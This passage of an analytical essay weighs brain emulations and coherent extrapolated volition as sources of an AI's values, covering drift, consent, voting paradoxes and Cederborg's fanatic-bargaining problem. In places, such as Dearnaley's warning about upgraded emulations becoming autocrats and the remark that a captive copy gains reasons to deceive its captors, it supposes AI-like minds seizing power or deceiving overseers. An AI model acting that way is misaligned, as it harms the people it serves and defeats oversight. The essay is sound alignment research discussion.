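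He also concedes that drift is a problem. After the upload, the two have different experiences, so the emulation would have to keep studying its original just to remember what she wants. Wyeth suspects that strong alignment usually decays into the weak kind, or sometimes into something worse. Speed would make this harder to prevent. He thinks an emulation running 10,000 times faster than its surroundings might go insane. At that speed, waiting ten minutes for the original to answer a question would feel like 69 days.

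One reader objected that he had held different values ten years earlier, so a fast copy would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change, and that he feels protective of his younger self. The reader thought this was mostly an illusion, since people approve of whatever values they now have. Both could be right. Affection for a former self is good evidence for the weak claim, because it suggests that the copy wouldn't want its original dead. But it is poor evidence that the copy would carry out its original's wishes, since few adults live by the wishes they had at fifteen.

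Self-regarding values cause a different problem, even without drift. Wyeth wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and wouldn't be satisfied if somebody else solved them. An exact copy of him would have the same wish about itself. A woman and her copy can both work to keep her children safe, but they are rivals if each wants to live in her house with her husband. A commenter on Christiano's proposal warned that if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people could direct the AI to serve them instead of anyone outside.

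### What power does to a decent person

An emulation that was perfectly loyal to its original would not necessarily serve everyone else. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that it is dangerously wrong to assume that an emulation must be aligned with human values because it has them. Stalin had human values, and they did not benefit Russia's citizens. People invented locks and police forces because they are not aligned with one another. A really well-aligned agent would want nothing for itself and care only about what was best for others, and even the most loving parents are not that selfless.

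Dearnaley thinks that law keeps ordinary people in check only because their abilities are similar. Emulations might run faster, copy themselves and upgrade their own minds. If somebody with Stalin's morals upgraded himself to an IQ of 10,000, an IQ of 1,000 would not help his rivals. Dearnaley therefore thinks society would need a well-aligned AI, smarter than any emulation, to police emulations, which reverses the hope that they will solve AI alignment. He considers uploading people without such an AI more dangerous than AI.

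His historical evidence is weaker than it looks, as he partly recognises. The people who became autocrats may not be typical, because most of them wanted power and fought for it. Somebody chosen for never having sought it might do better. But he also warns that even a very moral person with superhuman abilities could become an autocrat who manages everyone's life in detail. H, the person Christiano imagines, is in a similar position. They have no army, but their number would determine what a very powerful AI does, and nobody could appeal.

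Wyeth's readers raised the same worry. One described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argued that an AI perfectly aligned with such a man would threaten everyone. Wyeth answered that he would emulate more than ten people, so the others could restrain anyone who turned out to be evil. This is sensible, but it means no longer relying on one person. The reader also doubted that humane emulations could compete with the stranger and cleverer minds that some companies would be willing to build. Wyeth admits that emulations would probably be less efficient, and hopes that regulators, or the emulations themselves, would find a way round this.

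An emulation that only advises is much less dangerous than one that rules. If a panel of living people can read its arguments and reject them, a selfish conclusion does limited harm. This safeguard weakens as the arguments become harder to follow, and much of the reason for wanting an emulation to reflect for centuries was that it could follow arguments too long for ordinary people.

### Why it might matter who the person is

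A woman who hopes to survive through her emulation needs it to be her, with her memories. If the emulation is meant to provide careful moral reflection for an AI, any sound and decent human might do, and it wouldn't matter if the copy had lost some personal memories. In Christiano's scheme, the person can consult a community on the hard questions. They would have to be sane, fair and willing to listen, as many people are.

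An emulation used to reflect on values can therefore be less accurate about the person's past than one meant to let her survive, but it must be more accurate about her judgement and motives. A copy with slightly less sympathy for strangers than the woman herself might satisfy her family and still be a disaster as a source of values.

The main evidence that a particular person is sound and decent is her track record. Friends and colleagues have watched her for decades, in situations where she could have lied or taken advantage of somebody and didn't. That record is evidence about how her brain works, including the parts nobody understands, but it supports trust in a copy only if the copy's brain works in the same way. So the copy's accuracy still matters, even if nobody cares about her survival.

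She earned her record of good conduct under ordinary conditions, with colleagues, critics and a normal lifespan. Even a perfect copy of her would have no such record for a century spent with unlimited computing power. This favours arrangements such as QACI, where the person works briefly in surroundings like those in which others came to trust them.

### A judge rebuilt from her papers

Suppose the official responsible for an AI's goals wants to take them from a judge who died ten years ago. She decided 3,000 cases in thirty years, and lawyers on both sides thought her fair. Nobody preserved her brain, so the builders emulate her from her genome, rulings, letters and several long interviews. Where these leave gaps, the builders give the copy the traits of a typical judge.

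The copy agrees with the judge on 90% of the rulings that the overseer withheld from the builders, but a baseline model of judges in general agrees with her on 85%.

Now suppose she was honest for a reason she never told anyone. A corrupt official had ruined her father, and she would have refused a bribe even if nobody could ever have found out. A typical judge, let us say, refuses bribes mainly to protect their reputation, so the builders give the copy this motive. In a courtroom, where others are watching, both motives lead to the same rulings. The overseer can update the odds with Bayes' rule:

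odds after the rulings = odds before × P(rulings | principle) / P(rulings | reputation)

The two probabilities are the same, so their ratio is 1. If 30% of judges are honest on principle, the overseer should give a 30% chance that she was one of them, both before and after reading all 3,000 rulings, and another 3,000 wouldn't change that. A note showing that she once returned an overpayment nobody else had noticed would be much better evidence. If 90% of principled judges and 30% of the others would do this, the ratio is 3, and the chance rises from 30% to 56%.

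Without such a note, the overseer knows that the copy shares many of the judge's opinions about law and, if the builders are honest about their methods, that its reason for behaving well came from a typical judge rather than from her. Her reputation is therefore no evidence about what the copy would do with nobody watching, which is the situation it would face as the source of an AI's goals. Her name would make the copy riskier to use if it led people to check it less carefully than they would check a stranger.

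A partly accurate copy of the judge can lose most of her advantage over a long run. Suppose she would resist a given temptation 99% of the time and a typical judge would resist it 90% of the time. The copies that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys covered 44% of the distance between baseline and ceiling on moral attitudes. If her copy covered 44% of the gap between a typical judge and her, it would resist about 94% of the time.

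| | Resists one temptation | Resists fifty in a row |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 99% | 61% |
| The rebuilt copy | 94% | 5% |
| A typical judge | 90% | 0.5% |

The table is too pessimistic because it treats each temptation as independent, when somebody who resists the first ten will probably resist the next. Survey attitudes are also only a rough guide to conduct. Still, a fairly small loss of accuracy can matter a great deal if one lapse is enough to spoil the result.

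If the judge's motive lay in the structure of her brain, and the brain was well preserved, a sufficiently detailed emulation made from a scan would have that motive too, even if nobody had heard the story about her father or could find it in the scan.

The overseer could also let the copy build its own track record by advising on real cases for years while people check the results. Testers could restart it from the same state and present it with thousands of situations, including some in which it believed that nobody was watching. This would be much better evidence than a resemblance to the judge, but it would work equally well for an emulation of no one in particular, so it removes much of the reason to rebuild her. The copying method needs a track record too. A commenter on *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?* doubted that anyone would trust values derived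 from brain scans without decades of experience showing that scans did better than introspection.

### Choosing someone, and getting their consent

Choosing the person to emulate is already a moral decision. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that it is far from obvious AI should be aligned with human preferences at all, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. An overseer who rules these people out is relying on values that didn't come from the emulation. One of Wyeth's readers noticed a similar difficulty with his suggestion to choose the first uploads for their skill at philosophy. Such people are much more likely than others to be atheists, and religious people would have reason to object.

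*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that after choosing a person, the designers must also decide at what age to copy them, what surroundings to give them and how long to let them think. Even deciding whether the emulation should feel hunger is difficult. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, but knowing what hunger is like is part of what makes people care about those who are hungry. These choices matter little if careful thinkers all eventually reach the same conclusions. According to the post, this is possible but too uncertain to bet the future on, which seems right given how long philosophers have disagreed.

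The clearest advantage of choosing a living volunteer is that she can consent. She can be told what the copy is for, how fast and how long it will run, whether anyone will edit it, and what happens to it afterwards. She can refuse, or insist that the copy be allowed to stop. Dearnaley observes that people who knew that uploading meant slavery presumably wouldn't do it, unless it was their only way to escape death. The copy will be a separate person and may change its mind, so her agreement doesn't settle everything. But the copy will remember having agreed, and it can judge whether others are keeping their promises.

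The rebuilt judge has no such memory unless the builders invent one. The real judge might have left written permission, as people who make mindfiles could. Even then, she would have agreed on behalf of somebody like herself, and nobody asked the person to whom the copy's typical traits belong. A generic emulation has no original who could have agreed. It could give its opinion once it was running, but by then it would depend on its makers for its surroundings and continued existence, so its agreement would not mean much.

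Dearnaley thinks uploads need human rights. An upload would inherit its original's vote and have to share it with any copies it made of itself, so nobody could win an election by duplication. This rule doesn't help with a generic emulation, which has no biological original to inherit from, and it helps little with the judge's copy, since her own vote ended when she died.

One reader of *3. Uploading* suggested that, in a desperate situation, people could edit, monitor and control an emulated human, which might make it safer than an artificial network they understood less well. The reader admitted that this would be dystopian. Editing the copy would also undermine the argument for trusting it based on the original person's track record, because each edit makes it less like her. A well-treated copy of a decent woman has her reasons to cooperate, but holding the copy captive gives it new reasons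 to deceive its captors, and nothing in her record shows how she would behave in captivity.

A purely hypothetical H might avoid these problems, since nobody would be running it. But an AI trying to predict H very accurately might have to run something close to an emulation, perhaps many times and without anyone knowing. The volunteer's agreement should therefore cover what the AI may simulate to predict her, as well as any copy that people run.

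## Taking values from a generic human or from many people

An AI's designers could also look for values that don't depend on one chosen person. Three plans for doing this are easy to confuse:

- Researchers study how human beings in general make decisions, and build an improved version of that process into an AI.
- Builders raise a generic emulation and ask it what the AI should do.
- Builders emulate many individuals and combine their answers.

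Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the usual starting point for all of them, although it doesn't quite match any.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without giving him what he wanted. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew the facts. That is easy to work out here, but much harder when Fred would need years of education to understand the question.

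CEV extends this to everyone alive. The AI tries to predict what people would want after four changes:

- They know more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes.
- They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI should then ignore his decision to kill.
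- They have grown up further together, so that they influence one another instead of each thinking alone.

The AI acts only where the resulting wishes largely agree. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. For example, if people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

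He includes everyone because he thinks programmers have no right to a bigger say than other people. He asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building such an AI and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to include the whole world, and he thinks he should follow the same advice. This counts against taking values from a wise judge or a panel of philosophers, since the al-Qaeda programmers would choose very different judges and philosophers than he would.

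Like Christiano's definition, CEV only needs the AI to estimate a result, so nobody has to run an emulation. Yudkowsky defines the goal by imagining a detailed model of each person's mind, which the AI improves and then leaves to think for a year or grow up for fifty years. He would rather the AI avoided models so detailed that they became people themselves, even if its predictions were less accurate. He suspects that a population may be easier to predict than an individual. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with something, but unsure about any one of them. He thinks even very crude models might be enough for a few emergency measures.

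Today's learned imitations somewhat support this, because they predict people in general much better than they predict individuals. But nobody has data to check what people would want after these changes, and the same is true of one person's centuries of reflection.

### Finding the species' decision procedure

Mitchell Porter, who objected to leaving the hard work to imaginary uploads, read CEV as a research programme that scientists could begin at once. They would:

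1. use neuroscience to find the procedure by which human beings make choices;
2. improve that procedure by its own standards, so that it becomes what people would want it to be;
3. build the improved procedure into an AI.

Porter imagined making an AI friendly to the roundworm *C. elegans* to show that the task was an ordinary scientific one. Researchers would work out how a worm makes decisions, decide how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI. He accepted that humans are far more difficult and raise new considerations, but he saw no fundamental difference that would require emulated people to do the research.

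The worm example supports him less than he hoped. Neuroscientists still can't explain how a worm's 300 neurons produce its choices, so they are unlikely to explain a human brain's choices soon, though AI could speed up their work. The worm also makes the second step look easier than it is. A worm moves towards some chemicals and away from others, but as far as anyone knows it has no opinion about which of its urges it would be better off without. People do, and they get many of these opinions from parents, priests, books and arguments. So researchers would need to know what people have learned before they could improve the procedure by its own standards.

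A model of the species would probably contain hunger, fear, a liking for company, some sympathy for others, envy, hostility to outsiders, and the ability to pick up a language and a morality from the people nearby. It would contain few answers to the moral questions that an AI most needs to get right, such as whether eating animals is wrong, how much people owe to strangers, or whether a promise to the dead still binds. If the human decision procedure is a template that each person's life fills in, the template alone doesn't answer these questions. Ancient Romans had much the same innate drives as people today, yet many of them saw nothing wrong with owning slaves.

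Such a model could still help an AI avoid most of the futures that everyone would hate, which would be very valuable. It would capture only what humans have in common, such as disliking pain, needing other people and not wanting to die, so the AI would have to get its view of a just society from somewhere else.

### Raising someone to ask

An emulation raised from infancy would develop adult opinions, but its makers would have strongly influenced them through its upbringing. They would have to decide whether the child grows up speaking Arabic or Danish, with siblings or alone, rich or poor, religious or not, and whether its carers punish it for lying. They would also have to choose the society it lives in. A child raised among five kind researchers in a virtual house would not learn how to live with people who dislike it.

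Leaving the child to develop "naturally" is not an option. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no idea in its mind that it ought to become an adult human, since that idea comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that amplified a baby's own wishes might produce a kind of super-infant. Parents already decide how their children should develop. Wyeth remarks in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that parents partly create agreement with their children by imposing values on them, and that most people find this uncomfortable when they think about it. Mistakes in raising this child, however, could affect everyone rather than one family.

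Skipping childhood doesn't help, because an adult brain generated from statistical rules would also have memories and opinions, and these would depend partly on the engineers' rules.

The builders might not notice how much they were choosing. Yudkowsky lists several fallbacks in case CEV produces something horrible, including an "idealized generic human", a generic human with a push towards altruism, and an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow programmers about three attempts, because anyone who keeps trying until they like the answer is choosing the answer themselves. Choosing freely among k candidates gives log₂(k) bits of influence, so three attempts give about 1.6 bits. An upbringing with only 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million versions (2²⁰), so choosing freely among them gives the builders 20 bits. They could reduce this influence by fixing the upbringing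 before seeing any results, although somebody would still have to choose it.

A better use of generic emulations would be to raise many from the same starting point in very different societies and look for values they all come to share. Those values would depend much less on any one builder's choices. But this would mean creating many children for an experiment, and some would have to grow up in harsh or bigoted surroundings for the comparison to work. The eight billion people alive today have already had different upbringings, and we could ask them about their values without harming anyone.

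### How much people disagree

The phrase "human values" suggests more agreement than there is. The online essay *Don’t use the phrase “human values”* argues that readers can't tell whether the phrase means the writer's own values, most people's values, or the values people would reach after reflection. It adds that writers often assume, without argument, that everyone would eventually value the same things.

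People in a single country disagree a good deal. In Park and colleagues' American survey, about four in ten answers differed from the most common answer to the question. The survey covered facts and habits as well as morals, so this is only a rough guide to moral disagreement. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, though neighbouring countries had become more alike.

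A person who is typical in every way is therefore very rare. Suppose opinion splits 60 to 40 on each of 20 unrelated questions. The chance that a randomly chosen person is in the majority on all of them is

0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 27,000

Real opinions come in clusters, so the true chance would be higher. But a generic emulation would almost certainly hold some views that most people reject, even if it were normal by every test.

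### Drawing people at random

Emulating a random sample of people reduces this problem. If a fraction p of the population holds the majority view, the chance that most of a sample of n people (with n odd) take the minority's side is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to (n − 1)/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| How opinion splits | One person | 25 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
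|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 40% | 15% | 2% | Almost never |
| 55 to 45 | 45% | 31% | 16% | 0.07% |
| 51 to 49 | 49% | 46% | 42% | 26% |

Using a hundred people instead of one makes a big difference on questions with a fairly clear majority, but little on close questions, where it probably matters less which side wins.

These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to be in the sample. But volunteers for brain scanning would be unusual people, and a project in one rich country would mostly recruit its own citizens. Even with a perfect lottery, somebody would have to decide who is eligible. Yudkowsky would start with the humans now alive and include chimpanzees only if those humans' extrapolated wishes favored it.

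The figures also assume that the copies are accurate. A large sample averages out random copying errors, so each copy could be a bit less accurate than a lone emulation would have to be. It doesn't remove an error that all the copies share. Suppose 60% of people support a policy, but the copying method turns one in five supporters into opponents and no opponents into supporters. Then only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the copies support it. A majority vote of 101 copies gives the wrong answer about two times in three, and a majority vote of 10,001 gives it almost every time. The language-model copies that Peng and colleagues tested had shared errors of this kind.

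### What a vote leaves open

A vote counts how many people want something but leaves out how much they want it. Imagine a dam that would slightly benefit 60 people and flood the homes of 10. If each of the 60 gains 1 unit and each of the 10 loses 8, the total is

60 × 1 − 10 × 8 = −20

and the dam should not go ahead. If the builders decide that nobody's preference may count for more than 1 unit, the total becomes 60 − 10 = 50, and it should. An emulation would help with part of this, because testers could find out what each person would give up to save their home. But they would still have to decide how one person's units compare with another's.

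Mathematics can narrow the options. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) thought that a theorem by John Harsanyi was more relevant, and for an AI that handles uncertainty this seems right. Harsanyi assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, maximises the expected value of some utility function, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, give or take a constant:

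U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the choice in the dam example depends entirely on them. It also assumes that utility functions can represent people's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that they can't represent many of them, because people hold some values that they can't measure on a common scale. A man who won't sell his father's grave at any price may be unable to compare its value with money. The paper proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role instead of humanity's combined preferences. A medical AI would then follow the standards for a good doctor, which people can discuss and write down without emulating anyone.

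Votes can also go round in circles. Suppose three emulated people rank a hospital, a school and a park:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Hospital | School | Park |
| Ben | School | Park | Hospital |
| Chloe | Park | Hospital | School |

Two of the three prefer the hospital to the school, two prefer the school to the park, and two prefer the park to the hospital. If they vote on the hospital and the school first, the hospital wins that vote and then loses to the park. If they start with the school and the park, the school wins that vote and then loses to the hospital. So whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

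If the same 40% of people are outvoted on every question, a larger sample only makes their defeat more certain. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%, and he dislikes the prospect. But he doesn't want to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would rather let one trusted person look at the outcome and switch the AI off if it is terrible. Including everyone was supposed to avoid having one person judge on everybody's behalf, but this person could only veto the outcome, which is much less dangerous than choosing it.

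Drawing one person at random to settle each question would let minorities decide in proportion to their numbers, but it would also risk giving a decision to someone who would do something monstrous. If one person in a thousand would, the chance of drawing at least one of them in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

### Would reflection bring agreement?

Many of these difficulties would shrink if people agreed more after careful thought, and Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect that they would. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. He also says that hatreds tend to cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up.

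A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects a lot of agreement about whether slavery is wrong and much less about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. The disagreement about ice cream is less of a problem because people can eat different flavors. The commenter adds that human brains are very similar and that people have already converged a lot on morality. Jackson and Medvedev's results are a reason to be careful with that last claim, although forty years of surveys can't show what people would think if they knew more and reasoned better.

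AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* suggests that people who cooperate now might want very different futures. A utilitarian and a Christian might work together to reduce poverty today. Given enormous power, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each could see the other's future as a terrible loss. People's values may agree in familiar cases partly because people learned them from those cases, and an AI could make unfamiliar ones possible. AI Impacts also gives a possible reply, that the two might agree after enough reflection. A contributor to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* takes this view, and doubts that Catholicism would survive reflection. Many Catholics would say the same about utilitarianism, so the strength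 of the reply depends on the evidence about where reflection leads.

History can't show whether an ancient Roman would have rejected slavery after thinking hard about it. Modern Italians reject it, but conquest, trade and new religions can change a people's values without anyone having reflected. We also can't conclude that the Roman would have kept his slaves, since he never had the chance to hear the arguments.

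Wyeth writes in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that he doesn't believe in "human values", which he considers a kind of Platonism, and that he supports only aligning one AI with one person. He suspects that even dedicated altruists would each build a slightly different ideal world. He thinks a person's values are about as complicated as their mind, and he isn't sure that they always settle into one stable form.

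His last point may be the most serious for CEV. The order in which a woman hears two arguments, or her mood when she hears them, might determine which one convinces her. In that case she has many possible extrapolated wishes, and there is no obvious way to choose among them. Builders could test this with emulations by running a hundred copies of her, giving them the same arguments in different orders, and comparing their conclusions with those of a hundred copies of another person. The choice of whom to emulate would matter a great deal if her copies agreed with each other but not with the other person's, and hardly at all if they disagreed with one another just as much. Current imitations can't replace emulations in this test, because they tend to respond far too strongly to small changes in a situation.

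Wyeth is probably right that humans don't all share a single set of values, but CEV doesn't need them to. In a later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI does only what most people would predictably agree on wanting after reflection. For example, nearly all of them might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips. An AI that acted on a few agreements like that would do a lot of good while leaving most moral questions open. There may also be many futures that almost everyone would be glad to live in. If so, people could reach different conclusions after reflection and still find each other's acceptable. Disagreement is most dangerous if the AI has to find and bring about the single best future.

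Wyeth can't avoid combining people's values either. The many emulations he wants would have to bargain and vote much as people do now, and they would face the same questions about how to weigh strong preferences and how to treat minorities. The difference is that they could change the rules as they went along.

### When the group's wishes harm its members

Thomas Cederborg thinks the danger remains even if everything works as its designers intended. His paper *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) examines a version in which each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI should do. To stop a narrow majority from taking everything, they must negotiate as if a lottery would decide the result, with each vote equally likely to be drawn, although no lottery takes place.

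Now suppose that a tiny number of fanatics want the AI to hurt everyone else as badly as possible. Their delegates threaten to vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise, unless the others accept a milder one. Let ε be the fanatics' share of the votes, M the harm that the worst punishment would do to an ordinary person, and L the harm of the milder one. An ordinary person's delegate does better to accept the deal whenever

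L < ε × M

If one person in a million is a fanatic, L is 1 and M is 10 million, then refusing carries an expected loss of 10 and accepting carries a loss of 1. So the delegates of nearly eight billion people vote to have those same people punished, although they could easily have outvoted the fanatics. The milder punishment can be horrific, because a sufficiently clever AI can always think of something far worse. Putting everyone's preferences on the same scale doesn't help. If 0 stands for the worst thing that could happen to a man and 1 for the best, even centuries of torture may score 0.9999, and the parliament will treat him as almost indifferent to the torture.

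The example needs very few fanatics, and it's easy to believe they exist. One of Wyeth's readers mentioned ancestors who already had freedom of worship but left to found communities where nobody could disagree, and preachers who seemed pleased that Hell exists. A reader of Cederborg's post thought the point would have been clearer with a smaller example, in which five people share out cake and spankings and can get a bad result if one of them is a sadist.

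In a 2023 note on Arbital's CEV page, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a lottery. Cederborg notes that nobody had spotted the flaw for over a decade, which is worrying in a plan that people might have only one chance to carry out.

Cederborg's remedy is to give each person a say over wishes that concern them. The AI would count a wish about Steve only if the wish showed concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics would then have nothing to threaten him with. The rule is attractive but hard to state exactly. A fanatic who sincerely believes that suffering will save Steve's soul would describe punishing him as concern for his well-being. And if Steve beats his children, a wish to stop him is about both him and them, so the designers would have to make sure he couldn't veto it.

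*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) extends the argument to every AI that does what a group wants. Steve is one person among billions, so he has almost no influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts, however it combines people's wishes. Cederborg concludes that launching any such AI would be a terrible risk for almost every individual. He argues that groups and individuals are different kinds of thing, so there is no particular reason why serving one should be good for the other. For example, a man who uploads his mind may get what he wants while every cell in his body dies.

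This broader conclusion is less convincing than the thought experiment. A group's wishes come from its members, nearly all of whom don't want to be tortured and care about others who don't want it either, whereas the man's cells have no opinions about what happens to him. Yudkowsky's original version, which lets strong objections block an action, would give the fanatics little to bargain with. A group might also want each person to have most of the control over their own life, which many countries already support through private property and personal rights. But nothing guarantees that it would. If most people strongly wanted to hurt a small minority, a method that only measured the balance of their wishes might let them.

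The two men also disagree about which mistake is easier to undo. Yudkowsky prefers to start with the group because humanity could later choose to give each person control over their own life, while a system that began with individual control couldn't change its basic rules. Cederborg wants the protection from the start because someone the AI is torturing can't wait for the group to reconsider. Cederborg's case looks stronger for protection against deliberate harm, because a single failure could be worse than death and few people would ever regret having the rule.

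A reader of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubted that any of this would come up soon, arguing that AI that follows instructions is easier to build than AI with the right values, and that the people paying for it would rather it served their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that he hoped the reader was right. Companies do seem to be building AI that follows instructions, but this leaves power with whoever gives the instructions, and they would still have to decide whose wishes count.

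Cederborg's rule would also require the AI to know about particular people. The AI could use a model of people in general to predict what most of humanity would want, but to find out whether Steve would approve of a particular wish about him, it needs to know about Steve himself. It can ask him while he is alive.
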